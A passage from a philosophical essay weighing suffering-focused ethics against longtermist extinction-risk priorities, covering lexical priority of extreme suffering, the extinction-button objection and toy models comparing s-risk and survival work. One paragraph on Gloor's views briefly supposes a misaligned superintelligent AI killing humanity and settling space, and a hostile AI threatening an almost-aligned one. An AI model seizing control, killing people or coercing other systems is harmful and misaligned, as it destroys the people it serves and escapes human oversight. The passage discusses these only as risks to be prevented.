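Vinding replies that a defender could accept this result if the line falls between mild discomfort and genuine pain. But in his book he suggests that it falls where people can no longer consent to their suffering, and suffering just below that point is much worse than discomfort. He also accepts in the book that, in theory, a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any duration of intense suffering that someone can still endure. In practice, he says, intense suffering that goes on long enough will almost surely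 become unendurable. He also argues that other theories contain a similar jump, since the faintest pain is worse than any number of neutral moments. But neutral moments add up to nothing because each is worth nothing, whereas a year of suffering just below the line is already terrible.

Ord presents the problem as a chain of levels of suffering, from agony down to a pinprick, in which neighbouring levels are almost indistinguishable. If agony is infinitely worse than a pinprick, some level must be infinitely worse than the one just below it, which seems absurd. Without such a step, agony is only finitely worse. For example, if the chain has 1,000 steps and each level is at most twice as bad as the next, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times as bad as a pinprick.

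A finite ratio could still be enormous, though. If one happy year makes up for a pinprick, as Ord supposes, it might take as many as 10³⁰¹ happy years to make up for the agony, far more than the 10⁶⁰ years of human life that Bostrom estimates the reachable universe could support. Ord's argument neither supports nor rules out so extreme a ratio, and someone who accepted that ratio would judge any achievable future much as a believer in lexical priority does.

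Vinding suggests that the line may be blurred. Neighbouring levels of suffering might be too close to rank, so that lexical priority holds only between levels that clearly differ. Alternatively, the severity of suffering might jump at some point, as a spring snaps when stretched slightly too far, and losing the ability to consent might be such a point. Both are possible, but a snapping spring loses only a finite amount of force, and a sudden jump in severity would not by itself explain why no amount of happiness could make up for the suffering.

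Mogensen shows that rejecting lexical priority raises problems too. He starts from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that whenever we add happy lives, also adding enough lives that are not worth living would make the overall change bad. He also assumes that we can always rank two outcomes, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

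If one tortured life were no worse than some number n of barely bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion × n barely bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. By the second claim, enough barely bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. A single tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

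Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion and considers which assumption to give up. If we can't always rank two outcomes, it still follows, more weakly, that no number of happy lives can make up for ten billion tortured ones. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in 10¹⁸.

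One could also deny that barely bad lives can always outweigh excellent ones. Suppose each life has one score for deep matters, such as meaning and autonomy, and another for trivial pleasures and pains. We add up each score across lives, and the deep total always takes precedence. A tortured life with scores of (−10, 0) is then worse than any number of slightly bad lives at (0, −1), but eleven excellent lives at (1, 0) more than make up for it. Nebel develops a related theory in *Totalism Without Repugnance*. A theory like this implies that torture is worse than any number of headaches, as Vinding argues at length, but still allows great happiness to outweigh torture.

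Lexical priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Almost everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer unbearably. If reducing that chance always comes first, nobody should drive to a concert unless the trip helps reduce extreme suffering.

### Would extinction be better?

If preventing suffering matters most, the end of all sentient life might seem good. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, and Mogensen considers it the most serious problem for the lexical view too. He thinks it is weaker against the lexical view than against negative utilitarianism, partly because a proponent could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that it may never occur.

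Vinding concedes that, in theory, his stronger claim implies it would be right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life if the only alternative were for life to continue with extreme suffering. A button that removed only the extreme suffering might be better still. He asks readers who find this absurd whether they would press a button to create a world with as much extreme suffering as ours.

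In practice, Vinding firmly opposes any attempt to end life, because it would probably fail and leave a less stable and less compassionate world. Even if humanity did die out, a crueller civilisation might later settle our part of the universe. People who want to reduce suffering also need to cooperate with others, nearly all of whom want to avoid the worst futures, and violence would destroy that cooperation. He therefore thinks that even someone who cares only about minimising suffering should probably treat the prohibition as absolute.

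These practical reasons don't answer the theoretical objection, because they disappear if we stipulate that the button will work. Vinding adds that classical utilitarianism would in theory approve of killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. Knutsson (2017) notes that people who raise the objection often hold some other form of consequentialism. This is a good reply to a classical utilitarian, but it doesn't help against someone who rejects both views.

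Mayerfeld has a better answer. He distinguishes believing that it would have been better if the world had never existed from believing that we may destroy it. He holds that destroying sentient life would be wrong even if it were painless, because we must respect people's autonomy and their value as persons. This explains why we shouldn't press the button, but not why a world with people in it is better than an empty one. His answer is compatible with Vinding's broad claim, but not with the view that preventing extreme suffering outweighs every other duty.

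Whether people with such views should work to prevent extinction is a separate question. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that preventing pandemics and nuclear war is an unpromising priority for them, and may even do harm. If humanity died out, it could not spread suffering through space. But most catastrophes would leave survivors, and the civilisation they rebuilt might be more dangerous than ours. Gloor estimates that 80–93% of large catastrophes from these causes would only delay space settlement, so preventing them all would make settlement 10–20% more likely. The 10–20% figure seems to apply only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of one were 10%, preventing it would raise the probability of settlement by at most about two percentage points. Gloor tentatively thinks that the added risk of suffering in space outweighs the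 benefits of greater stability.

Gloor reaches a different conclusion about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. A misaligned superintelligent AI could kill everyone and still settle space, creating suffering minds wherever they were useful to it. Alignment could prevent that, but a near miss might be worse than complete failure. An almost aligned AI might try to create happy minds but produce miserable ones, or a hostile AI might threaten it with outcomes that humans find terrible. He expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to near misses, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them.

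Gloor also thinks that moral uncertainty and cooperation should temper these conclusions. Someone unsure whether to accept a suffering-focused view has reason to preserve humanity so that later generations can decide. But he considers this argument weaker than it looks, because wise and compassionate descendants would probably avoid the worst futures, and most of the danger lies in futures where such people are not in control. He thinks a fair compromise would be for people with downside-focused views not to increase the risk of extinction, and for work on preventing extinction to be combined with some effort to reduce s-risks.

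## Can s-risks come first if happiness and suffering count equally?

Someone with k = 1 needs a factual reason to put s-risks first, because her values don't favour preventing suffering over creating happiness. Many longtermists think the facts show that preventing extinction should come first instead. They expect that if humanity survives, people will on the whole try to make things good, so the future will hold far more happiness than suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz work through this case in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018).

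### Will the future be good on balance?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by extrapolating from the present. Most people find their lives worth living. Most farmed animals live on factory farms and probably have lives worse than not existing, and insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one. In their model, spreading this mix of humans and animals through space is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human on the first rule and a thousandth on the second. Since the answer depends on this arbitrary choice, they leave the question open and turn to a more abstract argument.

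That argument compares what future agents will want for others with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future agents could value what we value (parallel preferences), things we are indifferent to (orthogonal) or things we consider bad (anti-parallel). Because so many preferences are possible, agents whose values drift away from ours will probably be indifferent to our concerns rather than opposed to them. Altruists will therefore use more resources than sadists. They could also build minds designed for bliss, which would hold much more welfare per unit of resources than digital workers whose feelings are a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the happiness created this way could plausibly outweigh the side-effects of indifference. They conclude that settling space has negative expected value only on relatively strongly suffering-focused views.

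Indifference is the weak point, as they acknowledge, because it was enough to produce factory farming. Parallel preferences may not be safe either. Values that favour survival and expansion will tend to spread furthest, and a civilisation that values life for its own sake could fill planets with wild animals and consider this good even if the animals suffered.

Althaus and Gloor, in their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, nevertheless concede that at k = 1 the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above one, and plausibly well above it. They object to an estimate of 1,000,000 to 1, which they had heard from some prominent effective altruists. No model of the far future deserves that much trust. Suppose a model predicts a million units of happiness and one of suffering, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the future will hold half a million of each. The expected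 amounts are then 995,000 and about 5,000, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. The 1% chance of error reduces the ratio by a factor of about 5,000, though 200 to 1 is still very favourable.

Althaus and Gloor add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with an enormous amount of it, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

Later writers have not settled the matter. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay from the Sentience Institute, sets out arguments on both sides. It distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, from quality risks, which affect how well their lives go, and suggests moving some resources to quality risks if the future looks less valuable than longtermists have believed. One contributor to the 2025 *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week* called the value of a surviving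 civilisation positive, "but not robustly so". Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may be largely or even completely ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on balance. Someone that uncertain no longer has the usual reason to work on survival. She can still be confident that a given future would be better without its worst suffering, but she would need to know how to prevent that suffering.

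### What each kind of work would have to achieve

Even a confident optimist has to ask what additional effort would change. Let extinction be worth 0. Let a typical surviving future contain 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and an s-risk future 10 units of suffering and no happiness. At k = 1 these are worth +100 and −10. A given budget can either move a probability a from extinction to the typical future, or move a probability b from the s-risk future to some outcome worth 0. The first gains 100 × a and the second gains 10 × k × b, so s-risk work does more good if

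b > 10a / k

At k = 1, s-risk work must shift more than ten times as much probability as survival work to take priority, while at k = 10 it only has to shift more than survival work does. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption per row and gives the value of b/a above which s-risk work takes priority.

| Assumption | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 1 |
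| The s-risk future contains 100 units of suffering | 1 | 0.1 |
| The typical future contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering | 10 | 0.1 |
| If we die out, others create a future with 30 units of happiness in expectation | 7 | 0.7 |
| Averting the s-risk leads to the typical future | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The last row makes the largest difference at k = 1. If flourishing would replace the catastrophe, averting the catastrophe gains 110 units, slightly more than averting extinction does. But 100 of those units are happiness, so a symmetric utilitarian would have almost as strong a reason to avert an empty future. Her reason for averting the catastrophe is mainly that it would prevent a good future.

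The row about other civilisations comes from a point by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. If we go extinct, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or extraterrestrials might settle our region. We have less reason to prevent our extinction if we expect these successors to do well, and may have more if we expect them to do badly. For example, our descendants might create a future worth −10, while our extinction would leave an even chance of a future worth −30 or one worth 0. Extinction then has an expected value of −15, so our survival gains 5 units.

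Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count benefits that the table leaves out. Work against pandemics or nuclear war prevents many disasters that would not cause extinction but would leave survivors with worse values and institutions. They roughly estimate that preventing these disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Including this value would raise the threshold in the first row from 10 to 15 at k = 1.

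### Is s-risk work easier or more neglected?

A symmetric utilitarian can accept any argument that b is large compared with a without changing her values. Althaus and Gloor give two. First, they say that creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires hitting a small target among all possible outcomes, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier. Second, when they wrote, the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation that had made s-risks its main focus, so the easiest opportunities to reduce them were probably still available.

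The bullseye argument compares s-risk work with building a utopia. But preventing extinction also means avoiding one kind of bad outcome, so it doesn't obviously require better aim than preventing s-risks. The argument is also in tension with its proponents' claim that s-risks are more likely than they look because many different routes lead to them. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of 9.6%, but closing one completely would lower the total only to 8.6%. Additional routes make the disaster more likely, but they also mean that closing any one route achieves less, unless a single measure can close many together.

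How much neglectedness matters depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose extinction has a probability of 10% and attracts 100 times as much money as s-risks, and that the proportion by which an extra dollar reduces a risk is inversely proportional to the money already spent on it. An extra dollar then reduces s-risks by a proportion 100 times as large. If s-risks have a probability of 0.1%, a hundredth of that of extinction, the two effects cancel and b = a. At k = 1, survival work is then still ten times as valuable on the original numbers. If s-risks have a probability of 2%, b = 20a and s-risk work is more valuable.

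DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, which challenges this step. He also notes that counting only specialists can make s-risks look more neglected than they are. If political polarisation makes s-risks more likely, everyone who works against polarisation for other reasons is already helping. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that reducing extinction risk has a practical advantage, because we know of specific extinction risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, whereas many efforts to improve the distant future are less urgent and less likely to have lasting effects. They admit that they don't know how large this advantage is.

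### Are the worst futures worse than the best are good?

Besides ensuring survival, a symmetric utilitarian might prioritise reaching the best futures over preventing s-risks. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilisation that survives could still fall far short of its potential. If the best feasible future were worth 10,000 and the typical one 100, moving probability from the typical future to the best would gain 9,900 units per unit of probability, 990 times the gain from emptying the s-risk future in the original example. A future that achieves a small fraction of the best need not be grim. As a comment in the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction. Caring about the quality of the future can therefore lead a symmetric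 utilitarian to prioritise something other than s-risks, unless the worst futures are about as bad as the best are good.

Chi (2024) argues in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* that a given amount of resources may produce more disvalue than value. Many people think the best things in life are complicated mixtures of love, meaning, beauty and friendship, while extreme pain is simple and still extremely bad. Complicated experiences may take more computation, and so more energy. Gloor, commenting on Chi's post, adds that utopias might take up more room because many people want real relationships with other minds that have their own memories and make their own choices. A private virtual world in which all the other characters are invented for one person's entertainment would disappoint them. A dystopia doesn't need other minds, and being repetitive and solitary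 may even make it worse.

An otherwise good future could be bad overall if suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness. In one of their rough estimates, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on opposite ones. If suffering takes a hundredth of the resources needed for something equally good, those agents will create 40 units of value for every 100 of disvalue.

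A commenter on Chi's post, calebp, doubted that bad things are simpler than good ones. Friendship has a counterpart in hostility and love in hate, and a program simulating two enemies might be no shorter than one simulating two friends. Michael St. Jules replied that complicated evils exist, but that nearly everyone recognises a simple one, extreme suffering, and there is no comparable agreement about a simple good. A person tortured in a solitary simulation is in a terrible state whether or not his beliefs are true, but many people may think that someone made happy there by the false belief that he is loved doesn't have anything very valuable.

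Another commenter, River, objected that the worst possible suffering could outweigh the best possible happiness while expected happiness still exceeded expected suffering. Chi agreed, and said the argument concerned only the range of outcomes. If the best future is worth +1,000 and has a 30% chance, and the worst is worth −10,000 and has a 1% chance, the best adds 300 to the expected total and the worst subtracts 100. But a positive expected total doesn't settle whether s-risks should come first. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to extinction gains 100 units, while moving one from extinction to the best future gains 10. The worst future's low probability limits how much s-risk work can achieve in total, since there is only one percentage point to remove, and it may also make that point harder to remove.

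The argument from complexity does not work for everyone who starts from k = 1. A classical utilitarian values pleasure however simple it is, and a mind designed for simple bliss may be just as easy to create as one in agony. In *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), Thomas Hurka says that a world of intense but mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing. Anyone who agrees, and thinks the pleasure and the pain are equally intense, now has a k above 1 for pleasure and pain, though she may still accept a symmetry between the best lives and the worst.

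A hedonist could reach a similar conclusion through biology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pains much more intense than their pleasures. This argument keeps k = 1 and changes only the amounts of pleasure and pain, but it is about evolved creatures and provides little evidence about designed minds. Althaus and Gloor grant that an indifferent process might accidentally create happy minds as well as unhappy ones.

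Chi also argues from preferences, saying it seems odd to create crowds of people who crave green cubes in order to give them green cubes, but bad to create them and withhold the cubes. St. Jules adds that if newly satisfied preferences count fully, it could be good to alter someone's mind against their will so that they abandon their family for green cubes, provided they are satisfied enough afterwards. These are reasons to count frustrated preferences and ignore satisfied ones, as antifrustrationism does, so accepting them means giving up symmetry altogether.

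Another approach keeps the same values but changes the decision rule. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts the longtermist view of what is good but argues for a decision theory that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one such theory, developed by Lara Buchak, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p² and the chances are 10% for the s-risk future, 40% for extinction and 50% for the typical future. A small shift a toward survival is then worth about 100a, and a small shift b out of the s-risk future about 18b, so the threshold at k = 1 falls from 10a to about 5.6a. If survival has an 80% chance and extinction 10%, the threshold falls only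 to about 8.9a.

Moderate caution narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Pettigrew does not use the theory to support s-risk work. He concludes that risk-sensitive theories do not recommend longtermist projects and sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He expects many people to take this as a reason to reject either consequentialism or the longtermist's view of what is good.

### What if someone is unsure about k?

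Chi observes that some people suspect the worst suffering is worse than the best happiness is good, but hardly anyone suspects the reverse. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord make a similar point in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). If we average over the views we find plausible, we should act as though suffering mattered at least slightly more than happiness.

How much more depends on how we compare the views. Suppose someone is 90% confident that k = 1 and 10% confident that k = 100. If a unit of happiness has the same value on both views, a unit of suffering counts on average for 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the threshold in the original example drops from 10a to about 0.92a. If instead a unit of suffering has the same disvalue on both views, a unit of happiness counts on average for 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. Their effective k is then 1.11, and the threshold is about 9a.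 The same doubts lead to s-risk work under the first convention and usually to survival work under the second, and neither view determines which convention is right.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord raise a different difficulty in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). They study the rule of maximising expected moral value, which multiplies an option's value on each theory by one's confidence in that theory and adds up the results. On the total view, the value of settling space grows without limit as the number of happy people grows. On some rival views, such as one that looks at average welfare, this value has a fixed upper limit. If someone has 1% confidence in the total view, counting each happy life as one unit, and 99% confidence in a rival view that opposes settlement by at most a million units, settlement has the higher expected value once it adds more than 99 million happy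 people. Critical-level views, which count a life as good only if its welfare exceeds some positive level, also keep their influence at large scales.

This result removes support for s-risk work from views with bounded stakes, but it does not favour k = 1. A view that adds up all welfare and multiplies suffering by 100 is just as unbounded as the symmetric view, so both gain influence. On critical-level views, a large future can even look worse, because lives barely worth living count as bad. The rule also has the awkward consequence that very little confidence in a view with lexical priority could override everything else.

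Althaus and Gloor prefer to model moral uncertainty as a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to one's confidence in it. Delegates for a suffering-focused view with a tenth of the seats could bargain for some spending on s-risks but could not take the whole budget. Someone certain that k = 1 would give such a view no seats, so the argument from moral uncertainty applies only to people who are undecided.

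One argument for keeping humanity alive is that wiser people could then choose what to do. Gloor thought this argument was weaker than it looks, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree. They modelled the value of letting later generations decide whether to settle space. The option was worth only 0.07 when the 90% range for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9. Those generations would need both good values and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to go ahead.

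### Work that both sides can support

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the broadest efforts against extinction promote peace and international coordination, which should also make wars, arms races and careless development of AI less likely. DiGiovanni's broad ways to reduce s-risks include building stable political institutions that encourage compromise. People with very different values of k could fund the same work.

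Suppose one donor has k = 1 and another has k = 10, and each can fund one project. Using the values of the original example and measuring probability in millionths, a survival project achieves a = 1.2, an s-risk project achieves b = 2.2, and a shared project achieves a = 1 and b = 1. The first donor values these projects at 120, 22 and 110, and the second values them at 120, 220 and 200. If they choose separately, the first will fund the survival project and the second will fund the s-risk project. Together, those two projects are worth 142 to the first donor and 340 to the second. If both donors fund shared projects instead, the totals are 220 and 400.

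The gain depends on finding projects that serve both aims nearly as well as specialised ones do. Even if work against extinction improves international coordination, it isn't necessarily the best way to do so, since a donor who mainly wants coordination can fund it directly. Some work serves only one aim. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which could help humanity survive a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races than we have now.
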